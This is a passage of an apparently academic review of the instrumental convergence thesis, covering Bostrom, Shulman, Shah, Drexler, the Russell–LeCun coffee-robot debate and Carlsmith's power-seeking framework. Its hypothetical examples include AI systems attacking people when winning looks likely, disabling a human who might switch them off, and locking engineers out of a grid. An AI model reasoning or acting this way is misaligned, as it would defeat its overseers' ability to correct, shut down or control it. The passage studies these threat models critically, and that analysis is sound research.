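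In *Superintelligence*, he moved this argument into the main text and tried several versions with a million paperclips. An agent that wants at least a million keeps making more in case it has miscounted, and one that wants exactly a million keeps counting and inspecting the ones it has. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help, because the agent can never be completely certain that the total is within those limits.

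Bostrom also considers an agent that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. He objects that the first such plan it thinks of might be the most extreme one. But he makes an exception for agents with a special kind of motivation system, and for goals that penalise plans with very wide effects on the world.

### Recognising a reason

Bostrom makes explicit the premise that an agent can reason its way to its instrumental goals only if it notices the reasons for them. He writes that a more intelligent agent is "more likely to recognize the true instrumental reasons for its ...", so the convergence thesis is a better guide to the behaviour of more intelligent agents. This is why he concentrates on machines far more intelligent than any human.

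Nine years later, Carlsmith made a similar idea a separate condition called *strategic awareness*, which requires the agent to plan with a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. Bostrom had instead expected recognition to increase with general intelligence, other things being equal, but he also granted that a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational in every domain. For example, a system could design catalysts better than any chemist without knowing that someone pays for its electricity. Its skill at chemistry would then be no reason to expect it to seek money.

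Greater intelligence can also help an agent see when a means isn't worth pursuing, as with the fifth check on the paperclips. In the book, Bostrom added that there may be important instrumental reasons nobody has thought of yet. If an agent discovered them only at a very high level of intelligence, its behaviour could become harder to predict.

### What the book kept and changed

The formal statement in *Superintelligence* is almost the same as in the 2012 paper. Bostrom changed "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". "Situated" is a reminder that circumstances matter, but "a broad spectrum" is no more exact than "many". He kept the stronger introductory sentence about almost any intelligent agent.

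He made a larger change in how he used the thesis. He had ended the paper by warning that a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people while this served its goal, then turn on them if it expected to calculate more digits that way. In the book, he combined convergence with the orthogonality thesis and the possibility that the first superintelligence would gain a decisive lead over everyone else. From these he outlined an argument that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. Gallow notes that Bostrom hedged most of his claims and never formulated this argument carefully.

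### How wide is "wide"?

To call an outcome the default, one needs some idea of how common the dangerous goals would be among the machines people build. Knowing that a wide range of goals is dangerous isn't enough. Gallow proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each. For example, a machine that can either seize a factory or leave it alone could want the results of either act, with any of infinitely many strengths. If "a wide range" meant only a large number of goals, both acts would be convergent.

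Bostrom presumably meant variety as well as number, since resources can help with calculating pi, making paperclips and creating life. But a varied set of goals can still be a minority. Suppose researchers list 1,000 goals, and more resources are worth pursuing for 300 very different ones. Those 300 goals are a wide range, yet there is a 70% chance that a machine given a random goal from the list would have no reason to pursue resources.

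Later writers have tried to be more exact. Tarsney interprets the thesis as a claim about *most* final goals, which requires some way of assigning probabilities to goals. Arbital refers to "most compactly describable goals", which excludes the countless goals that would take too long to state. Gallow's draft assigns probabilities to desires, and in an online discussion of it he asked anyone who rejected his method to suggest another. He knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so the "wide range of situations" is even harder to measure.

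Even with a measure of possible goals, we would not know which ones people will build into AIs. In the paper, Bostrom says that it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human values. In the book, he adds that a programmer who wanted to get an AI working as quickly as possible would choose a simple goal for this reason. This prediction about programmers is not part of the convergence thesis. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, argued that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it an extremely broad spectrum of goals, but that doesn't establish which goals they will choose.

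The goals people choose could make the thesis less or more important. If a company builds ten systems and gives them all goals from the 700 for which more resources aren't worth pursuing, the other 300 don't matter. But if customers mostly want agents that will run profitable businesses for decades, nearly every system might have a reason to acquire resources, even if only a small share of possible goals would give it that reason.

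Some defenders thought the stronger wording was justified. A commenter on Richard Ngo's post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* recalled that goals that had seemed safe, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, failed when people worked through the details. The commenter thought people at the time could reasonably have concluded that the "vast majority of possible goals" would lead to disaster, even if they published only the "wide range" claim, but agreed that later work on bounded goals and on measuring an agent's impact had made exceptions seem less impossible. The failed attempts are some evidence that safe goals are hard to specify, but much weaker evidence about the proportion of all possible goals that are safe, since nobody has considered most of them.

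The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a more direct answer. It says that superintelligent systems built with current methods could end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or shape. If this is true, designers' intentions are a poor guide to the goals their machines will have, and the range of possible goals matters after all. But this is a claim about how training works, and researchers would have to establish it separately from Bostrom's thesis.

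## Does being rational guarantee the kind of goals the argument needs?

Omohundro and Bostrom both wrote about agents with goals, but neither spent long on whether advanced AI would be such an agent. Other researchers took up that question in the following decade. A machine can be perfectly consistent and still have no goals that power would help it achieve. Rationality therefore doesn't guarantee power-seeking, although some had thought it did. They reasoned that a rational machine would have to maximise expected utility, and that such a machine would seek power. A forecast of power-seeking needs a separate premise about the machine's goals.

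### When a machine with these drives would attack

In 2010, Shulman kept the assumption that AI would have goals and asked when a powerful machine indifferent to people would attack them. He answered by comparing what the machine could expect from attacking and from cooperating. The chess robot would get 60 million games from cooperation, 100 million from victory and none from defeat, so it would do better by attacking only if its chance of winning was above 60%.

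Shulman suggested two ways to make an attack less attractive if nobody can build a reliably safe AI. People could build systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. If the robot has no use for more than 60 million games, it gains no more from victory than from cooperation, so it has no reason to attack even if it is sure to win. People could also commit to sharing more with the machine. If they promise it enough computing time for 90 million games, attacking is only worthwhile if its chance of winning is above 90%. But the promise has to be credible. If the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their word, and expects them to scrap it otherwise, cooperating is worth just 45 million games to it.

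An attack requires a machine that doesn't care about people, wants more than it expects people to give it, and thinks its chance of winning is good enough to justify the risk. Omohundro's drives explain, at most, why the machine would want more.

An AI with a poor chance of winning may still attack, however. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that an AI with rivals may do worse by waiting. Suppose the chess robot expects another AI to seize most of the world's computers next year, which would leave the robot only 10 million games. It should now attack if its chance of winning is above 10%. Sotala adds that such a machine might only want enough independence to defend itself against stronger AIs, rather than to take over the world, but could still kill millions of people in the attempt.

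*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes the argument for an AI takeover seriously but accepts that it depends on the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

### A robot that only twitches

Shulman's comparison applies to a machine with a utility function over things like chess games. The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to have a utility function was the *coherence argument*, which began with Omohundro's traveller who pays to go round in circles. The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can suffer a sure loss, and a sufficiently advanced agent would avoid this by maximising expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, added that any process strong enough to produce a very capable agent would also remove inconsistencies that people could predict. Many people then added that expected-utility maximisers are dangerous because they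 seek power.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted much of this and denied that it showed anything alarming. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, provided that the function can depend on the whole history of the world. Take any *policy*, meaning a rule that says what the agent does after each possible history $h$. Then score each action $a$ like this:

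$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent earns 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and no other behaviour can earn more.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it has ten moments to act, and at each one it can either twitch, which scores 1, or roll towards a charger, which scores 0. Twitching every time scores 10, and rolling towards the charger once lowers the total to 9. The robot therefore maximises its utility function by constantly twitching, and it has no reason to seek electricity.

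The scoring needs a small change if someone can unplug the robot halfway through, because the robot would then lose the points for its remaining twitches. We can instead give each twitch 0 and every other action −1. A robot that twitches until someone unplugs it scores 0, while one that stops twitching to guard the plug scores −1. The robot that keeps twitching therefore maximises expected utility and has no reason to protect itself.

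Nobody can exploit this robot either. It won't respond to a travel agent who offers it a series of trades, because it only twitches. If she takes its money anyway, it loses nothing it values.

The same move weakens the case of the traveller. Paying $3 to go from Chicago to New York, Memphis and back to Chicago is a sure loss for someone who cares only about which city he ends up in, but a fair price if he enjoys the round trip. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, imagines an airline that boasts of having exploited such a passenger, though the passenger isn't worried. We can't identify a loss without already knowing what the agent wants, and we were supposed to learn something about that from the coherence argument.

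Shah agrees that the theorems can have stronger implications when the outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. An agent then can't justify circular trades by valuing the trading itself. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be restricted in this way, and notes that functions with this restriction can't capture everything people care about.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because part of it could predict the future very accurately and know how to bring about different outcomes without this knowledge affecting its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But that makes the reason to expect goal-directed AI a claim about what people build, which needs evidence about engineers and customers.

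He also observes that Omohundro included goals in his definition of an intelligent system and never derived them from rationality. Readers who inferred goals from the theorems reversed his argument.

This distinction is still easy to miss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls Omohundro's drives "goal-independent" and argues that an agent with a harmless goal is dangerous if it is competent enough to see people as a threat to that goal. This may be true of an agent that wants to play chess, but the drives arise only if people could interfere with the agent's goal. The twitching robot has a utility function too, yet people can't threaten anything it values by unplugging it.

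### Repairing the coherence argument

Several people thought Shah was right only in a narrow, technical sense. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez agreed that the reasoning was sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

One way to look for that connection is to ask how much the utility function helps us predict behaviour. The twitching robot's function only restates its policy, so we can't write it down until we know everything the robot will do. "Win at chess" is much shorter than a list of a strong player's moves in every position, and it helps us predict moves in positions nobody has seen. When a short description of a goal predicts a lot of behaviour, it seems reasonable to call the system goal-directed. Shah similarly expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function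 to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But the coherence theorems don't imply that the function will be simple, so its simplicity is an extra premise.

Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) is probably the best defence of the older view. She argues for a tendency towards goal-directed behaviour, where others had claimed a logical guarantee. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview by her research group, AI Impacts, concedes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. That leaves the question of what happens as a partly incoherent system becomes more coherent.

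Suppose an office assistant has picked up two habits in training. One part of it sorts the company's files by date, and another part sorts them by customer. It switches between them every hour, undoing its own work each time. If it notices this and settles on a single order, it gets more done, and an observer could more easily tell what it is trying to do. If it can now also see that a faster computer would help, it has a reason to want one, and its conflicting habits had partly hidden that reason.

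This kind of pressure is plausible, and it could matter a great deal for systems that people train to be useful. But it works on the assistant because the assistant already has preferences about the state of the files. The twitching robot is not undoing its own work, so it has nothing to correct. The defence therefore supports the claim that if a system cares somewhat about how the world turns out, becoming more coherent will probably make it pursue those concerns more effectively. It does not establish where the concerns come from or whether they are large enough to make power worth having.

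In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step. He argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which prove that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as an expected-utility maximiser. One condition is *completeness*, which means that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The theorem assumes completeness and doesn't show that an agent without complete preferences will lose anything.

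Suppose the chess robot can enter a tournament in Memphis with a $100 bonus, the same tournament without the bonus, or a tournament in Chicago. It prefers Memphis with the bonus to Memphis without it, but has no preference between Chicago and either Memphis option. No utility function can represent these preferences, because Chicago would need the same utility as both Memphis options, which have different utilities. The robot seems open to exploitation, because it might swap Memphis with the bonus for Chicago, then Chicago for Memphis without the bonus, and so lose $100.

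The robot can avoid the sure loss, without having a utility function, by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Memphis with the bonus, it refuses plain Memphis and stays with Chicago.

Some critics replied that Thornley was using "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern result does connect intuitive conditions on preferences with expected utility. A more substantial reply goes beyond terminology and treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. If every member could gain by agreeing in advance to trade concessions, the agent is missing out on sure gains and may be under pressure to make its preferences more complete. On this view, as in Grace's defence, an agent may move towards expected-utility maximisation under the right conditions.

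Bales, too, concluded that the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, though he thinks working out why is useful for anyone trying to model advanced AI. Expected-utility models can still be useful. Economists use them for people, who don't satisfy all the conditions. But someone who uses one to predict that an AI will seek power has to defend the choice of utility function, because the model works equally well with one that values seeing rare birds and one that values amassing wealth.

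### Services with bounded tasks

If rationality doesn't guarantee an agent with far-reaching goals, advanced AI might take some other form. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that researchers had modelled superintelligence on the rational, utility-directed agent, which was first developed as an idealised picture of human decision makers. He proposed a different model, which he called comprehensive AI services.

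Drexler set out the reasoning as a chain of short questions and answers in a talk that January. According to *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so people can automate it, which leads to technology that helps improve technology. Eventually there is a service for any task anyone wants done, including developing new services.

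Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, summarised the model, in which developers would optimise services for specific, bounded tasks such as translation and medical diagnosis. On this view, the services together could surpass human abilities before anyone built a single general-purpose agent.

Drexler's model differs most clearly from Omohundro's story on self-improvement. Omohundro's chess robot rewrites its own code because it wants to play better chess in the future. In Drexler's model, one service might propose a faster search method, another might test it, and a company might then sell the improved chess program. The program improves without ever wanting to, and the service that proposed the method has no use for money once its job is finished.

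Drexler therefore treats as separate conditions two things that earlier authors had usually assumed came with high capability. The goals must reach beyond a bounded task, and a single system acting on its own account must be able to plan for them. He doesn't deny that such systems are possible. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that agents are one class of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress". He called his model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive.

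The forecast can be challenged because people may want agents even if progress doesn't require them. Someone who wants to earn money for years with little supervision would find it convenient to give the whole job to one machine. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but that he was sceptical about many of the conclusions. By 2025 companies were selling agents that could click, type and search on a user's computer. This is evidence that the market would not stop at translation programs, but it counts less clearly against Drexler's forecast, since an agent that orders groceries and then stops is still performing a bounded task.

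### The coffee robot

The same disagreement came up in public in the autumn of 2019, after Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted an opinion piece on Facebook advising readers not to fear the Terminator. He and his co-author, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. They said that humans have that drive because of their evolutionary history, and that machines would not have it unless someone put it there. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion that followed.

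Stuart Russell replied with a small *Markov decision process*, a model of choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If success is worth 1 and the chance of interference is 1%, leaving the button alone is worth 0.99 and pressing it is worth 1, so the best policy is to press it. In the text reprinted on the French website Parlons Futur, Russell stresses that the agent has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and calls the result "a simple mathematical observation".

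LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can switch it off then. He also thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add more safeguards when it misbehaved.

Russell and LeCun were contesting different assumptions. Russell denied that a machine needs a built-in instinct in order to protect itself, and his example proves this for the agent he described. LeCun denied that real machines would have goals like that agent's, which covered only coffee and which people could not correct, but he did not dispute the mathematics.

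If the example adds a safeguard that subtracts 0.05 from the robot's reward for pressing the button, pressing is worth 0.95, less than not pressing, so the robot leaves the human alone. If it later works for someone with a 10% chance of switching it off, not pressing is worth only 0.90, so it presses. LeCun is right that a designer can change what the robot does by changing its objective. But the designer has to set the right penalty for situations she may not have foreseen, and Russell doubted that people would reliably choose good objectives. He pointed out that Facebook itself had once maximised clicks and later stopped because that was the wrong objective.

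The AI researcher Alex Turner later reviewed the exchange on his website, turntrout, and found good points on both sides but also a lot of confusion. He thought the participants should have specified a model of the environment and the objectives they thought the agent might have, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that an agent would learn to seek it. Russell had shown that one objective in one environment leads to trouble, which leaves that probability unknown.

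### Ngo's list

Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) replaced the single word "agent" with a list of features that a system can have to different degrees. He named six:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
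- *Scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- *Coherence*: its parts work together on the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

The twitching robot may have a very good model of the world, but it isn't a consequentialist in Ngo's sense, because it doesn't choose its movements for their results. A translation service might plan each sentence carefully but have no goals beyond the text. Russell's coffee robot judges plans by their outcomes and understands that someone can switch it off, but it has no goals for anything after the coffee arrives. The earlier argument relied almost entirely on coherence, which is now one of six items.

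Ngo accepted that some instrumental goals are useful for many final goals. He argued that this leads to dangerous behaviour only if an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from those instrumental goals, and the agent keeps pursuing them even when the results are extreme. Omohundro had assumed these conditions without stating them when he described a chess robot with a reason to build a spaceship.

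Scale is also where Ngo and Drexler differ most. Ngo thought that even if developers trained a system only on small, bounded tasks, its goals might generalise beyond the scale of those tasks. Some humans have tried to conquer continents, for example, even though humans evolved in small groups where ambitions could only be local.

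## What did Carlsmith's three conditions add in 2021?

Ngo's list doesn't specify how much of each feature a machine needs before arguments about power apply to it. In April 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used three conditions instead: advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He called a machine that meets all three an *APS system* and limited his argument to such machines. This let him drop several assumptions that Omohundro had needed, including the utility function. But the conditions cover only what a machine can do and understand, not whether seeking power would be worthwhile for it, which he treated more fully in later essays.

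Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, using an argument with six steps. First, people become able to build APS systems. Second, they have strong incentives to do so. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the systems people use seek power and do enormous damage. Fifth, this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. He put the probability of all six at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

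### What each condition requires

A system has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include hacking, scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. The condition excludes machines whose attempts to gain power wouldn't be worrying. A machine doesn't have to match people at everything, so one that hacked better than any human could qualify even if it wrote badly. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar low and accepted that some APS systems would not be a great threat on their own.

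*Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, predicting where different actions would lead and picking one whose outcome she rates highly. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is more like a reflex. Carlsmith preferred the word "planning" because people will loosely say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but are unlikely to say that it is planning to.

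A planner has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses to make plans are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world around it. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

Carlsmith chose the second and third conditions to pick out the kind of thinking that makes arguments about the value of power relevant to what a machine does. A bank account might be useful to a program, but that can give the program a reason to open one only if it chooses actions for their effects and can represent what the money would do. Bostrom had tied the ability to recognise such reasons to general intelligence, and Carlsmith's third condition lets people check for that ability separately from general intelligence.

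Carlsmith counts a machine as a planner if it does something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. He doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the machine, which makes the standard practical for neural networks, whose inner workings researchers often can't read.

### What he did not assume

Carlsmith listed properties that an agentic planner doesn't need. It can lack an explicit objective function, and describing it as maximising expected utility doesn't have to be helpful. Its objectives can be complicated, short-term or dependent on circumstances. It doesn't have to plan constantly, modify itself or keep learning after release. It can also have few ways of acting on the world, since a system that only answers questions can qualify.

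Omohundro's chess robot of 2008 had nearly everything on this list, including the ability to rewrite its own code, which was its first step toward a utility function. Carlsmith's argument doesn't start with self-modification, so it needs none of the later steps. Thornley's objection that no theorem forces an agent to maximise expected utility therefore doesn't affect it. Shah's twitching robot isn't a counterexample either, because Carlsmith explicitly excludes robots that twitch randomly, along with forest fires and balls rolling downhill.

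He also allowed for a planner made of parts that don't plan, which is his answer to part of Drexler's case for specialised services. A company might automate its chief executive's job with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the four plan to raise the company's earnings, though none of them has that goal on its own. People could do some of these jobs as a check, though Carlsmith expected pressure to replace them as the machines became faster.

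Long-term goals are surprisingly absent from the conditions, since a machine with ten minutes to finish a job has little use for power that takes a year to acquire. Carlsmith agreed that short-term objectives would weaken the incentive to seek power, and later in the report he discussed them as a possible safety measure. He was doubtful about relying on them, because customers will want machines that run factories and companies for years, and training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term objectives even if nobody wants them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made long-term goals part of the premise in its 2025 restatement, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. This version is clearer, because a reader of the 2021 definition could easily conclude that any APS system has a reason to seek power.

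### Which machines met the conditions in 2021

Carlsmith tested his definitions on existing machines. The table gives his verdicts, except for the entry on MuZero's awareness, which applies his reasoning about AlphaGo.

| System | Does it plan? | Is it strategically aware? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| MuZero, which learns a model of a board game or video game and plans with it | Yes | No, its models cover only the game |
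| AlphaGo | Yes | No, its models cover only the board |
| Self-driving car | Yes, as far as he knew | Apparently not, since it models only routes and nearby traffic |
| GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text | Unclear | Only if it uses what it knows about the world to make plans |

AlphaGo has a goal, plans skilfully and plays better than any human. But if a technician goes to unplug it in the middle of a winning game, it will go on comparing moves, because its model includes only stones and positions. Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot would resist being turned off therefore doesn't follow for a machine like this, however well it plays.

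GPT-3 did not clearly meet a different condition, agentic planning. Its training text contained many descriptions of what people do with money, computers and political office. But writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a system an agentic planner. The system would have to choose its words because of the effects they would have. Carlsmith thought that GPT-3 might be doing something like this internally, and that its output couldn't show whether it was.

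The two cases suggest how someone could build a dangerous system without intending to. A company that wants a language model to run errands will give it objectives, tools and a way to act on its plans. The model already has the broad knowledge that AlphaGo lacked. Carlsmith noted that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation while training it on large amounts of internet text.

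Carlsmith was cautious about predicting which jobs would require planning or awareness. People had often argued that a machine would need some ability because humans use it for the same task, and he thought such arguments had quite a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, had little general understanding of what was going on, though driving seems to require it. He expected APS systems mainly because they would be so useful, and gave about a 65% chance that people would be able to build them at a feasible cost before 2070.

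### A claim about machines that are already misaligned

Carlsmith's version of the instrumental convergence thesis depends on some definitions. Behaviour is *misaligned* if the designers didn't intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. When a trading program loses money because its estimate of a share price was wrong, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. A system is *fully aligned* if no physically possible input would make it behave in a misaligned way. It is *fully PS-aligned* (short for "power-seeking-aligned") if no such input would make it seek power in a misaligned way.

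His thesis concerns an APS system that is less than fully aligned, and whose misaligned behaviour sometimes involves strategically aware planning in pursuit of problematic objectives. "In general and by default", he wrote, we should expect such a system to be less than fully PS-aligned as well. In symbols, with $X$ as the set of physically possible inputs, this is

$$\exists x \in X:\ M(x) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \exists x' \in X:\ S(x') \qquad \text{(by default)}$$

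Here $M(x)$ means that on input $x$ the system plans, with strategic awareness, towards a problematic objective, and $S(x')$ means that on input $x'$ it seeks power in a misaligned way.

Carlsmith's thesis applies to a machine that already has a problematic objective and is planning to achieve it, whereas Bostrom's began with almost any final goal. An office assistant whose objectives are exactly what its designers intended is outside Carlsmith's thesis, even if it regularly asks for more computing power. Carlsmith accepted that such a machine would also have reasons to want some kinds of power, but its objectives could include limits on how to get it. He therefore needed a separate argument that problematic objectives are likely, which he gives in the third of his six steps.

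The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a single possible input is enough to make it true. A machine that would seize a power station only if an asteroid hit Indiana during a lightning storm isn't fully PS-aligned, though it may never do any harm. A forecast depends on the inputs the machine will actually receive. Carlsmith calls a system *practically PS-aligned* if it doesn't seek misaligned power on any of those inputs.

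The words "by default" allow exceptions without indicating how many, a weakness they share with Bostrom's "wide range." If researchers trained ten misaligned planners and three did not seek power in any test, a defender could call those three exceptions to the claim, and a critic could answer that 30% is too many for a default.

### The grid that never thinks of power

Carlsmith called the thesis an empirical claim, although he also wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". A planner might not respond to that usefulness, however great it is. His example is an AI system in charge of an electrical grid.

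The designers want the grid system to supply electricity to two towns, A and B. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms. People in town B might die as a result, so the behaviour is misaligned and harmful. But the system isn't trying to get more computing power to improve its calculations, or to stop engineers from taking the grid away from it. The engineers can correct the problem as they would any other fault.

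In a second version of the example, the grid system has strategic awareness and makes elaborate plans to supply only town A, but never considers a plan that involves seeking power. Suppose, to add numbers to the example, that diverting town B's supply would give a 90% chance of keeping the lights on in town A. Locking the engineers out first might raise that to 99%, because they could no longer undo the diversion. The system's model of the world is good enough to predict this, but the system never considers locking them out.

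Carlsmith thought training might produce systems like this. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see, and this might also discourage the system from thinking about seeking power. He said it would be great news for safety if such systems were easy to make, because misaligned machines would then cause only limited harm.

But he suspected that it would be "a delicate dance". To supply town A reliably, the system has to predict what the engineers will do, since they might shut down a line for repairs. It must then use this knowledge in its planning without ever considering plans to stop them from interfering. People rarely consider murder when they make plans, but Carlsmith argued that they lose nothing by leaving it out, because murder hardly ever serves their objectives, if only because most people abhor it. He expected a sociopath in a lawless place to consider it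 much more often. The grid system would be in a similar position to the sociopath, since stopping the engineers could help it supply town A, yet it would have to never consider doing so.

A third version of the system considers locking out the engineers but rates any such plan very low. Its objectives then oppose power-seeking, even though they are still wrong about town B. Carlsmith found it hard to draw a sharp line between this case and the previous one. The difference could still matter in practice, because a system that rates the plan very low will reject it even after someone points it out, while a system that has never considered it may not.

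Carlsmith presented the difficulty of such pruning as his impression and gave no experimental evidence for it. The nearest thing to an experiment in this part of his report is a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI had trained two teams of simulated agents to play it, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but rewarding neither team for touching the blocks and ramps in the environment. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades, the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp into their own room before the seekers could use it.

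This shows that training can teach agents to control resources even when nobody rewards them for it. It is weaker evidence for Carlsmith's thesis, as he partly acknowledged, because it was unclear how much the agents planned, and the trainers weren't trying to discourage them from taking things. The agents may just have repeated whatever had worked, in which case the behaviour came from the training process and they might have developed it without meeting his conditions.

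Carlsmith also raised a deeper problem with his own concepts. He wanted to be able to predict that a machine will seek power in a given circumstance if it is pursuing a problematic objective there, power would help, and its models allow it to recognise this. He said he had tried to define planning and awareness so that such predictions would be valid. If he succeeded completely, the thesis can't be false, because a machine that ignored a useful source of power wouldn't count as a strategically aware planner. That would leave open whether any real machine fits the definition.

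The grid example requires a looser definition, since Carlsmith counts the machine as an APS system even though it ignores the lockout. Many more machines qualify under the looser definition, but the prediction that they will seek power can fail. An argument goes wrong if it uses the looser definition to show that a company's new assistant is an APS system and the strict one to predict that it will seek power. Carlsmith warned that people might mix up weaker and stronger concepts in this way, and thought this was one of the places where his argument was most likely to mislead.

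### Two objections about human beings

At the end of the same discussion, Carlsmith answered two objections that he noted were somewhat in tension. The first was that people plan with strategic awareness, yet many of them have no great desire for power. The psychologist Steven Pinker had joked that women are already an example of an advanced form of intelligence that didn't turn into a ruthless conquistador.

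Carlsmith replied that people's restraint depends a lot on their situation. Most have roughly the same abilities as those around them, the law punishes many ways of getting ahead, and many of those ways would violate their ethics. When power is easy to get, they take it, as with the billion-dollar cheque across the street. The reply is convincing about people, but if restraint depends on abilities, objectives and circumstances together, knowing that a machine is an APS system isn't enough to predict that it will seek power.

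The second objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and machines will have a different history. LeCun and Zador had argued this in 2019. Carlsmith answered that the argument for convergence is based on the usefulness of power, not on any analogy with humans. He added that some ways of training AI resemble evolution, such as having many agents compete in the same environment.

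Carlsmith took a stronger version of the objection more seriously. Developers can try to produce systems that don't seek power, whereas evolution had no such aim. They might succeed across all the situations that matter, and his reply doesn't rule this out. Whether they do depends on how well the restraint a system learns in training carries over to new situations.

### From three conditions to a longer list

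Other people soon adapted the premises. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, listed capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness among the preconditions of the argument. These are close to Carlsmith's three, but two differ in ways that affect what counts as evidence. Her goal-directed systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, which Carlsmith explicitly did not require. Situational awareness means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, and a system could know both without understanding what it could do with more computing power.

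Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. One suggested that the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system, and judged that the evidence for the whole argument was concerning but inconclusive.

Carlsmith condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an Oxford University Press essay collection. He changed the conditions in a 2024 post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and again in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* In the essay, he divided them into prerequisites of agency, motivation and incentive, and used *going rogue* to mean seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended.

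| In 2021 | In 2025 |
|---|---|
| Agentic planning | The AI can plan, its planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand, and it carries its plans through |
| Strategic awareness | It understands how it could gain power and what use the power would be, and it considers a plan for going rogue |
| Not a condition | It cares about outcomes in the world |
| Not a condition, but discussed as a safety measure | It cares far enough ahead to gain power and use it |
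| Discussed mainly in answering objections | Going rogue is its best option overall |

The second row makes the grid example easier to assess. Carlsmith now separated two reasons why an AI might never consider a plan. Someone fetching coffee doesn't think of taking over the world to get it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. A sociopath might not think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him. The grid system that never thinks of locking out the engineers is like the sociopath. Carlsmith argued that relying on such an oversight is more worrying, because people would be safe only as long as a very intelligent machine kept overlooking the plan.

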